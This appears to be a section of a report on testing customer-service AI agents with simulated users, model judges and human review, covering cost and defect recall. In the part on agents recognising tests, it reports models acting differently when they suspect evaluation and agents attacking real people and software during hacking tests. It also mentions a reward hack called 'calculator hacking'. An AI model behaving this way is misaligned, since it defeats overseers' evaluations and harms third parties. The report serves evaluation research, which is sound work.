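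## Whether simulated results hold for real users

A simulated customer can follow its script exactly and still behave unlike a real one. If real customers are vaguer, blunter or less patient, the agent may succeed less often with them and make different mistakes. Researchers have checked for such differences by having people and simulated customers do the same tasks with the same agent.

### The same shop tasks with people

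For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the shop customers in τ-bench. Each person read the instructions for four of the 18 tasks and typed messages to an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from those the agent solved in none of five runs with a simulated customer to those it solved in all five.

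The researchers also ran all 115 shop tasks with different models playing the customer. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The choice of model mattered less in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where agents may need to ask the user questions. Success ranged from 39.2% to 44.5% across three simulating models. Reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong, but a simulator can give plausible replies and still differ from people in what it volunteers or tolerates.

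On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, close to the simulated average of 50%. The averages were close because larger differences in opposite directions partly offset each other. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs.

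Part of this pattern would appear even if people and simulated customers behaved identically. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "never solved" tasks probably went unsolved by chance. The researchers appear to have used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to set the simulated score, which makes the hardest tasks look harder than they are.

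The overall success rate also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A developer who saw only the simulated success rate of 50% would not learn that the agent worked less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

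The kinds of error differed too.

| Error in the run | Simulated customers | People, lowest and highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Right action with wrong details | 32.2% | 23.2–45.8% |
| Required action missing | 17.8% | 15.8–25.3% |
| Action that the task did not call for | 5.6% | 7.6–13.3% |
| Required information missing or wrong in the agent's replies | 31.4% | 12.2–23.6% |

Simulation produced too many faulty replies and too few unwanted actions. For a café, unwanted actions are probably the more expensive of the two.

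Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40% of the failures with simulated customers and 62% of those with people. However, the participants were playing customers, and one who forgets a line of the instructions causes a failure that a real customer, who knows what they want, would not. The 45.2% is therefore not a good estimate of how the agent would do in an actual shop.

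### Customers who make it easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, between 451 people and 31 simulators. The people carried out all 165 of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. Its success rate fell below the human rate with four models trained specially to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

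The simulated customers wrote longer and more polite messages than people did. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained polite wording, compared with 15% of people's. In one illustration, a simulated customer opens with a full name, email address, order number and order date, where a person might ask only for help with "a return under Sarah". The agent doesn't need to ask the simulated customer which order they mean, so the test can't show whether it would have asked or guessed.

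Zhou and colleagues argue that such cooperation inflates success rates, but they did not vary each habit separately. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, simulated users who gave information too early slightly lowered the agent's success on average. The inflation may come more from simulated users' patience when something goes wrong.

The researchers combined six comparisons of behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Some simulators came much closer to people on success rates alone. GPT-4o's success rate differed from people's by an average of about 10 percentage points across difficulty levels, while separate groups of people differed from each other by about 8. A simulator can therefore produce a realistic success rate even when its conversations are unlike those of real customers.

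Telling the simulator to act more like a person does not easily fix the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. They recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions from simulation hold.

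### Realistic wording and realistic failures

A developer with enough real conversations can train a simulator on them. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues did this at the telecoms company Orange (*Evaluating Customer Simulators*, November 2026). They trained small models on about 88,000 support chats between customers and human staff, then tested whether classifiers and people could tell simulated conversations from real ones.

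Sixteen volunteers cast 333 votes comparing pairs of conversations. They rated the best trained model, which has only half a billion parameters, almost as realistic as real customers, and GPT-4o mini far lower. However, a classifier distinguished the trained model's whole conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy for GPT-4o mini was 100%.

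GPT-4o mini also served as a judge in the study, and it scored its own simulated customers as more coherent than the real ones. A developer who relied on that judge to choose a simulator would have picked the one that people found least realistic.

In the whole-conversation tests, the trained model played both the customer and the support worker. The study therefore measures how real the conversations look, but doesn't test whether an agent would fail in the same places with real customers. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found that a simulator can behave naturally and still give a misleading success rate. The paper compared several ways of giving a simulator a persona, using 483 human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, one method scored highest on a measure of natural behaviour, partly because its designers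 had tuned it on the same features. Yet its simulated success rate was 34 percentage points away from the human rate, compared with 21 points for the same model with no persona.

Simulated users of coding agents are also unrealistic in that they do some of the agent's work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that one simulator included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users. In one case, the real user complained that the display was not updating, while the simulated user identified the programming mistake and proposed a fix. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), some simulators asked the agent to rerun checks or review its changes when the real user never had. Either kind of message can lead the agent to fix a defect that it would have left in place for a real user.

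### Choosing between agents in simulation

Developers often only need to know which version of an agent is better, and a simulator that makes every agent look too good could still rank them correctly. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested this at Amazon with 25 agents, built from 14 models from six providers, most at two randomness settings. A simulated customer talked to each agent about τ²-bench's shop and airline tasks, producing about 3,700 runs. A model judge then read each full run, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored how well the agent had followed policy and resolved the request.

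The judge's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by verified success, which comes mostly from state checks. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order. The correlation was 0.93 when the researchers replaced the simulated customer with one built on a different company's model.

This high correlation depends on the agents' wide range of success rates. When two agents' verified success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. When they differed by less, it ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31% (95% interval 12% to 50%). These close pairs made up 30% of all pairs and 55% of pairs among the better half of the agents. Developers comparing successive versions of an agent usually have a close pair.

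Some of those 27 errors may come from chance variation in the verified success rates rather than from the judge. With about 150 runs per agent, chance alone moves a success rate by roughly four percentage points, so verified success may also rank two similar agents in the wrong order. Averaging the scores of four judges did not help, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Leaving pairs unranked when the judge's scores were too close cut the error rate on the remaining pairs to about 15%.

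The simulated customer's personality also affected the results. In a separate test of 12 versions of one agent, many of them deliberately impaired, the researchers replaced τ²-bench's usual customer with a mix of six personalities, including anxious and sceptical ones. Average success fell from 0.47 to 0.27. This drop is a good reason to test with difficult customers, but it doesn't show which mix of personalities resembles real customers.

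### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Bodhwani and colleagues also tested whether satisfaction can be used as a measure of task success. Three people rated 150 of the runs without knowing the outcomes. They gave 40 runs a satisfaction score of at least 5 out of 7. Of those 40, 23 (57.5%) had failed the task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a high satisfaction score did not help predict success.

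Treating any rating below 5 as a flag converts the counts into the measures used for judges. The raters flagged 63 of 86 failed runs and 47 of 64 successful runs, both 73%, so their net detection rate was zero. Ratings of helpfulness, clarity, respect and willingness to return were no more informative.

Suppose the café's agent politely and promptly tells a customer that the latte is on its way, but the order never went through. The failure appears only in the tool's response and the conversation reads well, so a person rating the experience gives it 6 out of 7. A model judge validated against such ratings should also give it a 6, and the more closely the judge agrees with people, the more reliably it will approve the failed order.

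In the study, two model judges' satisfaction scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the raters agreed with each other. Among the deliberately impaired agents, the raters gave the highest score to the one whose conversations were cut off in the middle of the task.

The judge used for ranking did better because its instructions asked about policy and outcomes, and it could see the tool calls.

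| Who or what rated the run | Runs rated | Failed among those approved | Failed among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on satisfaction | 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model judge, on satisfaction only | about 3,700 | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model judge, on policy and outcome | about 3,700 | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The published counts imply that the judge in the last row rejected about 80% of failed runs but approved only about 53% of successful ones. Its advantage was smaller on the 150 runs that people rated, where 48% of the runs it approved had failed.

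All of this assumes that the state check correctly identifies which runs failed, but such checks sometimes reject valid solutions. Zhou and colleagues asked the people who had held the conversations whether the task had succeeded. These users reported success in 71% of the runs that the check had marked as failed, and said that 33% of the runs it had passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses what users care about, while Bodhwani and colleagues conclude from a similar mismatch that measuring satisfaction misses failures. Both can be right, because a user may not notice a wrong refund, and a check may count a correct refusal as a success when the customer leaves with nothing. Someone would have to read the disputed runs to find out how often each happens.

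### Nubank's four versions and two live tests

The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from *Screen Before You Serve*, which compares simulated conversations with real customer conversations for four released versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. For each version, a model judge scored 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real ones that had not been used to set up the simulator, checking both sets for the same five kinds of failure.

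The simulated and real failure scores correlated at 0.74. Simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in between. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a strong model directly, ranked the version that was best in production as the worst. So the result supports Nubank's simulator but not simulation in general.

Four versions are too few to establish how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. A random ranking would match the real order at least this well one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders). The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.74 from four points runs from about −0.77 to 0.99. More conversations per version would make each score more precise, but only more versions could narrow that interval much. The same judge scored both sets, so a defect that it overlooks would be missing from both scores without lowering their correlation.

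Seven Nubank experts, working from the text alone, correctly labelled 77 of 100 conversations as real or simulated. Customers wrote no more than 50 words in total in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones.

Nubank then used simulation to choose agents for two live tests, each comparing a new agent with the existing one on separate groups of customers. One new agent handled a wider range of card requests. In simulation, three of its four revisions had a higher rate of unnecessary transfers to staff than the original. Developers had used simulated examples to revise the prompt of the fourth, which cut the rate from 22.4% to 16.0%. With real customers, the share who completed their request without asking for staff was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old card-delivery agent (95% interval 4.1 to 5.7). The agent's net promoter score, which is the share of customers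 who would recommend the service minus the share of detractors, rose by 36.7 points (32.8 to 40.6).

For the other test, Nubank tried 29 configurations of open-weight models in over 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it chose failed a check on information retrieval in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. Developers reduced these failures before any customer used the agent. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without help from staff rose by 8.8 percentage points (8.0 to 9.7), and the promoter score did not change significantly.

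These results show that developers can use an imperfect simulator to find agents that do better with real customers, but not how much of the gain came from simulation, because Nubank reports no live test of an agent that developers rejected after simulation or chose without it. The wider range of requests may explain part of the first gain. Both live measures can also miss defects, because a customer who received a wrong delivery date may finish without help from staff and leave a good rating.

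Guardrails AI makes the simulator, Snowglobe, and employs two of the paper's authors. The others work at Nubank, which now uses simulation routinely. An independent comparison across many more versions would be stronger evidence.

### When the agent recognises a test

Simulation can also mislead if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. It might follow the rules more carefully because it expects a grade, or less carefully because it takes the customers and their money to be invented. Suppose the café's agent places unconfirmed orders in 2% of ordinary conversations but only 0.2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of simulated conversations, the simulated rate will be

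0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%,

less than a third of the real rate, however realistic the customer's requests are.

Recent models often recognise tests. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, found that the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account, the November 2026 system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports even more signs that the model recognised OpenAI's evaluations.

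Agents can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of agents that had open access to the internet. Some of them took sustained action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In a review of its own incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

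A mistaken belief that nothing was real may not fully explain such behaviour. In October, AISI published an investigation of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

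These cases concern hacking and other serious misconduct. None of the comparisons of customer-service agents described here appears to have measured whether the agent recognised that its customers were simulated. It may well have had clues, since simulated customers write unusually long and polite messages.

One remedy is to start from real messages. Williams and colleagues cut off a real ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these replays as in real use, and far less often than in OpenAI's traditional tests. But the method covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would have responded.

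### The share of real defects that simulation reproduces

A developer would most like to know simulation's recall, the share of defects known from production that it reproduces. No published study appears to have measured this. Matching success rates don't show that recall is high, because simulated and production runs can have the same failure rate but entirely different defects.

Kantharuban and Mueller come closest to testing this directly. They replayed the 483 human conversations with simulated users imitating the original participants, and checked whether the same runs failed for the same reasons. Their best simulator scored 0.62 for agreement on whether each run succeeded, where 1 is perfect agreement. A simulator that matched the human success rate but assigned successes to runs at random would score about 0.50. No simulator scored above 0.24 for agreement on the type of mistake the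 agent made.

That second score is not a recall, because it leaves out every human failure that the replay turned into a success. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because the same person repeating the same task might run into a different mistake, and the researchers did not have people repeat tasks to check. A language model classified the failures, which came from study participants.

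Williams and colleagues use real traffic, but mostly to forecast how common known kinds of misbehaviour will be. When a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one GPT-5-series release to the next, their replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the replays predicted the direction of 84% of such changes correctly. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts for all 20 kinds were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

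They also report that an audit of replayed conversations would have found "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that was new in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But one defect, checked afterwards, isn't enough to estimate what share of defects simulation would catch. For the same defect in GPT-5.4, the rate estimated from replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

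The café could measure simulation's recall directly. It would list defects found without simulation, through complaints, incident records and human review of randomly chosen conversations. It would then restore the version of the agent that had those defects, run its usual simulated tests and calculate the share of the listed defects they find. The people who set up the tests must not see the list, and the simulator must not use the conversations in which the defects appeared, because it could replay them.

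People would read the simulated runs to see which defects occurred, and the café would separately record which ones its usual judge or state check flagged. This distinguishes a defect that the simulation never produced from one that the grader failed to flag. If a known defect, such as a double charge, depends on the real payment system, it should stay on the list and count as a miss.

If the simulated runs reproduced 18 of 30 known defects, the share would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%. The café would also have to report the number of runs, because more runs would reproduce more of the rare defects. The result would apply only to defects that someone had noticed in production, and unnoticed defects may be harder to reproduce.

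## Cost, coverage and recall side by side

A model judge that costs a few cents per run can still be an expensive way to find defects if people have to dismiss a hundred false alarms for each real defect. The price per run also excludes the work needed before the first run and after each change to the agent, which can cost more than the runs.

### What a run costs

Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per run for 30 to 40 minutes of work. The average run contained 5.7 errors, so each error cost about $2.20 and took roughly six minutes to find. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds, which brought the total time to nearly two hours per run, or about 20 minutes per error.

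Each error cost little to find because these runs contained many. If only one run in 100 had contained an error, an annotator working at the same pace would have needed 50 to 67 hours, and about $1,270 in pay, to find one. These runs were also very long, so a café conversation would take much less time to read.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judges on the same work. Three coding agents each attempted 55 tasks, and the judges decided which of the tasks' 365 requirements each agent had met. Three experts spent a combined 58 hours on their own verdicts and another 28.5 hours debating to reach a consensus. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, their time cost $1,297.50. A model judge that could search and open the agents' files cost $30.58 at 2024–25 prices and took just under two hours. A model judge without those tools cost $29.63 and took 11 minutes.

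Zhuge and colleagues calculate a saving of almost 98% by comparing one model judge with three human experts and a debate between them. One expert working alone would have needed about 19 hours, or $290, so the saving would have been closer to 90%. Both figures assume a wage of $15 an hour, which is low for people with more than five years' experience in AI, and a higher wage would increase the saving.

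The two judges cost nearly the same, but the one with access to files was closer to the experts. On one agent's work, it agreed with their consensus on 90% of requirements, compared with 60% for the plain judge. Judging was also a small part of the total cost, since running the three agents cost about $630.

More recent prices vary widely with the task. Bodhwani and colleagues put the cost at a few cents per conversation for testing an agent with simulated customers and a model judge. Judging enough conversations to decide whether to release one version of an agent costs about $0.60.

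Wu and colleagues report much higher costs for bug fixing with 2026 models. The agent's work cost an average of 4 yuan per task with DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash and 711 yuan with Claude Fable 5.1, or roughly $0.60 and $100 at seven yuan to the dollar. The judge's median cost was 33 to 86 yuan per task, depending on the agent, and a second model that reviewed the judge's decisions added 30 to 48 yuan. For the DeepSeek agent, grading a task cost over 20 times as much as doing it.

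The second model rewrote 41% of the judge's decisions, which included both the verdict and the simulated developer's next message. Dropping the second model to save money would often change the result, although a rewrite doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong.

Some checks cost nothing. Bodhwani and colleagues evaluated a program that only tests whether a conversation reached its end. It caught every conversation that was cut off, but those made up 3.5% of the 1,485 failures in their main test. In the rest, the conversation ended normally but the agent had done the wrong thing.

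### Set-up and upkeep

A good model judge can take weeks to build. Rosset and colleagues report that one researcher on the Universal Verifier spent three weeks on 32 experiments and ended with about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. The work also required human labels for 140 runs.

An AI research agent given the same job reached about 70% of the expert's quality in roughly a day. This result overstates what the agent can do alone, because it started with the expert's code and a description of the expert's design principles. Even with that help, its edits were mostly small, and it missed the larger structural changes that had helped the expert most. A developer might save time by having an expert design the judge and an AI agent tune it.

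Much of the work of setting up a simulation goes into making the user and the tools believable. Wu and colleagues spent 50 hours checking their simulated developer's messages before they were sent, or about 42 minutes for each of the 72 tasks. When a message was implausible, they changed the rule, prompt or stored facts that had produced it and regenerated it. One correction could improve many later messages, so the work did not have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. They also spend about one working day after each batch reading runs for new kinds of failure.

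At Nubank, most of the engineering effort went into connecting the agent to simulated tools. Developers had to keep the tools' definitions, login details and example data consistent with the real systems. Once this worked, generating 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes.

*Screen Before You Serve* reports that simulation made development 4.8 times faster. Nubank produced ten versions of its card-delivery agent in 212 days, or one every 21.2 days, and later produced five versions of its card-management agent in 22 days, or one every 4.4 days. Simulation may account for only part of this speedup, because the agents were different, the second started with prompts and tools from the first, and developers had gained experience in the meantime.

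Some set-up costs recur whenever the system changes. Luo and Gao advise remeasuring a judge's net detection rate after any change to the product, the traffic, the labelling guidelines, or the judge's prompt or model. A developer who changes models every few months should budget for new human labels each time.

### Cost per defect found

The *cost per defect found* is the total amount spent divided by the number of real defects that someone confirms:

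cost per defect found = (set-up + runs × cost per run + flags × cost of checking a flag) / defects confirmed.

Suppose the café's agent places an unconfirmed order in 1 of every 500 conversations, or 40 times in 20,000. A person takes five minutes to read a conversation or check a flag, which costs $2, and a judge costs 3 cents per conversation. These prices are invented, and the calculation leaves out set-up costs.

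A person who reads 200 random conversations and recognises 70% of unconfirmed orders has about a 24% chance of finding at least one. The review costs $400 and the reviewer finds 0.28 unconfirmed orders on average, so each one found costs about $1,430.

A judge with 20% recall that grades all 20,000 conversations will flag about 8 of the 40 unconfirmed orders, if its misses are random. At 95% specificity, it will also wrongly flag about 1,000 other conversations. Grading costs $600 and checking the flags costs about $2,000, so about three quarters of the money is spent on false alarms. The total is roughly $325 for each unconfirmed order found.

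Raising the judge's specificity from 95% to 99% would lower the cost per defect found to about $127. Doubling its recall to 40% would lower it less, to about $164. But with higher specificity alone, the café would still miss 32 of the 40 unconfirmed orders, so a lower cost per defect doesn't necessarily mean a better judge.

The café can check just a sample of the flags. If the same person reads a random 200 of the flagged conversations and again recognises 70% of unconfirmed orders, the chance of finding at least one is about 68%, compared with 24% for 200 conversations drawn from all traffic. The judging needed for this improvement costs $600.

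All of this assumes that the judge's misses are random. If its instructions omit confirmation, it may detect none of the 40, and the café will have spent about $2,600 without finding the defect. About two of the 40 would probably be flagged for an unrelated reason, but the reviewer would have to look beyond that reason to notice the real defect.

Simulation can find the same defect on demand if a scenario triggers it. Suppose the agent makes the mistake in half the runs where a customer asks for the total just after choosing a drink. Five runs of that scenario have a 97% chance of exposing it if the grader checks for confirmation. Adding more runs doesn't help if no scenario triggers the mistake.

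The number of scenarios that reveal no new defects matters more than the price of running scenarios. If a developer needs half an hour to write and check each scenario, and one in 50 reveals a new defect, finding each new defect takes 25 hours of work.

Cost per defect found has two weaknesses as a guide to spending. If an agent places eight orders without confirmation, the measure counts eight defects, though a developer may need only the first to fix the agent. It also gives a clumsy reply the same weight as a double charge. In the runs labelled by Deshpande and colleagues, most errors concerned the agent's output, such as wrong formatting or ignored instructions, and about 44% of those had low impact. A method that finds many of these low-impact errors could look cheap.

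### Which defects each method can reach

The table collects results from the earlier sections. The last column assumes that a state check grades the simulated runs. A person or a model judge could grade them instead, and the grading would then have the strengths and weaknesses shown in that grader's column.

| Defect | People reading runs | Model judge | Simulation with a state check |
|---|---|---|---|
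| Task left unfinished | Meta's reviewers caught 65% for one agent and 84% for another | 40% to 99% of failed runs caught, depending on the judge and the tasks | Caught if the scenario's expected result is right |
| Wrong item ordered, but the customer is content | Needs a search of the catalogue | Tools can help: on spreadsheets, they raised failures caught from 63% to 91% | Caught, as with τ-bench's wrong lamp |
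| Action that nobody approved or requested | Easy to overlook because nothing visibly fails | One judge caught 92% of side effects, but under 8% of its flags were right | Missed if the final database is correct |
| System drops something the customer said | Annotators marked 1 of 30 inserted cases as a failure | At most 2 of 30 from the conversation alone, 7 or 13 with the records | Caught if the missing detail changes the final database |
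| Invented promise or false statement | Often needs facts from the business | 18% of invented promises in one scripted test | Missed if the database and any required text are correct |
| Double charge inside the payment system | Invisible without payment records | Invisible without payment records | Can't occur unless someone programs it |
| Kind of defect that nobody has listed | Open reading can reveal it | May go unflagged or under the wrong heading | Found only if a scenario triggers it and the check covers it |

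The percentages come from different agents and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods precisely, but they do show that a judge's performance depends heavily on the kind of defect. Deshpande and colleagues found the same with eight models in 2025. The best F1 score was 0.70 for detecting that an agent had drifted from its goal, but 0.18 for detecting that it had lost track of earlier information or instructions, where nearly every model scored zero. Newer models would probably do better on both.

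All three methods are a poor choice for some defects. The café could find double charges more reliably by comparing the payment provider's records with its own list of orders.

### What Meta gained by combining people and a judge

Luo and Gao compared three ways of deciding whether an agent had completed the customer's task: a judge alone, reviewers alone, and both together. In the combined workflow, a stronger reviewer settles disagreements between the reviewer and the judge. The published recall is for completed tasks, so the third column of this table shows the share of uncompleted tasks caught, calculated from the published results.

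| | Completed tasks recognised | Uncompleted tasks caught | Accuracy | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-A, judge only | 53.8% | 87% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
| Agent-A, people only | 73.1% | 65% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| Agent-A, both | 76.9% | 85% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| Agent-B, judge only | 68.6% | 78% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| Agent-B, people only | 51.4% | 84% | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| Agent-B, both | 71.4% | 86% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

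The combined workflow was the most accurate for both agents. For Agent-A, it caught no more uncompleted tasks than the judge did alone, but it wrongly rejected fewer completed tasks, 23% instead of 46%. It caught 85% of Agent-A's uncompleted tasks, while people alone caught 65%.

The study was observational, and Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals or significance tests. The sample may also have been small. Agent-A's percentages exactly fit 78 conversations, 26 with completed tasks and 52 without, although a larger sample with the same proportions would also fit. If there were 78, the combined workflow classified five more conversations correctly than the judge alone.

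Settling disputes also seems to have introduced errors. The judge alone missed 7 of the 52 uncompleted tasks, and the combined workflow missed 8. If the same judge verdicts fed both results, the stronger reviewer must have wrongly overruled the judge at least once. Reviewers alone missed 18 of the 52. If their misses were independent of the judge's, only two or three tasks would have been missed by both, and settling every dispute correctly would have caught all the other uncompleted tasks.

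Repeated audits of the judge show a larger change. The table gives its net detection rate for two kinds of failure.

| Audit | Failures of the agent's own ability | Missing merchant facts |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| People working with the judge, last reported audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

By the last audit, the judge alone did about as well as people working with it on failures of the agent's own ability, and was 0.13 ahead of them on missing facts. Luo and Gao suggest that a machine may be well suited to searching a merchant's records systematically, but the 0.13 difference has no confidence interval either.

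A more continuous record for one agent in one market covers about four and a half months. The judge's net detection rate rose by between 0.17 and 0.55 on four measures, while the reviewers' rose by between 0.11 and 0.16. Meta changed many other things during that time, so the record can't show what caused the gains. Over the next ten weeks the judge stopped improving, and it lost about two fifths of its gain on missing facts.

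### Dividing the work, and objections to it

These results suggest using fixed rules and a judge to check every run, and people to settle disputes, check flags and read a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. Before each release, simulation would test situations that are rare or risky in real traffic, along with every defect that developers have repaired. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend a similar schedule for tests before release, with free checks on every change and a more expensive comparison against verified results whenever the judge or simulator changes or the candidate agents are nearly equal.

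One objection is that checking flagged conversations can take up all of the reviewers' time. In the café example, reading about 1,000 of them takes 84 hours. A manager who sees that flagged conversations contain more defects than random ones may stop the random reading, and then nobody will find the defects the judge misses.

Even a protected random sample finds only the judge's common blind spots. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 conversations that the judge passed and recognises 70% of defects. The reviewer has about a 75% chance of noticing a defect that occurs in 1 in 50 passed conversations, and a 13% chance if it occurs in 1 in 500. The café can combine reviews from several months, but only while the agent stays much the same. Once someone has thought of a rare defect with serious consequences, the money is better spent on a scenario or a fixed rule to catch it.

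Reviewers may also start to dismiss correct flags when nearly all flags are false, because people searching for rare targets tend to miss them. In the example, only about 1 flag in 125 is a real unconfirmed order. If reviewers wrongly dismissed half of the correct flags, the café would find four unconfirmed orders instead of eight, and each would cost twice as much to find.

The Meta comparison also supports combining people with a judge less strongly than it first appears. The combined workflow used a judge, a reviewer and, for disputes, a second, stronger reviewer, so it used more labour than either alternative. Some of the gain may have come from the stronger reviewer. A fairer test would give the people-only group a second independent reviewer and the same procedure for disputes, then compare the groups at equal cost.

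Combining human review with a model judge also doesn't protect against mistakes that both make, because those never reach the stronger reviewer. Luo and Gao note that at Meta both depend on the same definitions of failure, review of disagreements and reference labels. Someone outside that process, such as a member of the complaints team, could read some of the cases where people and the judge agree, without using the usual checklist.
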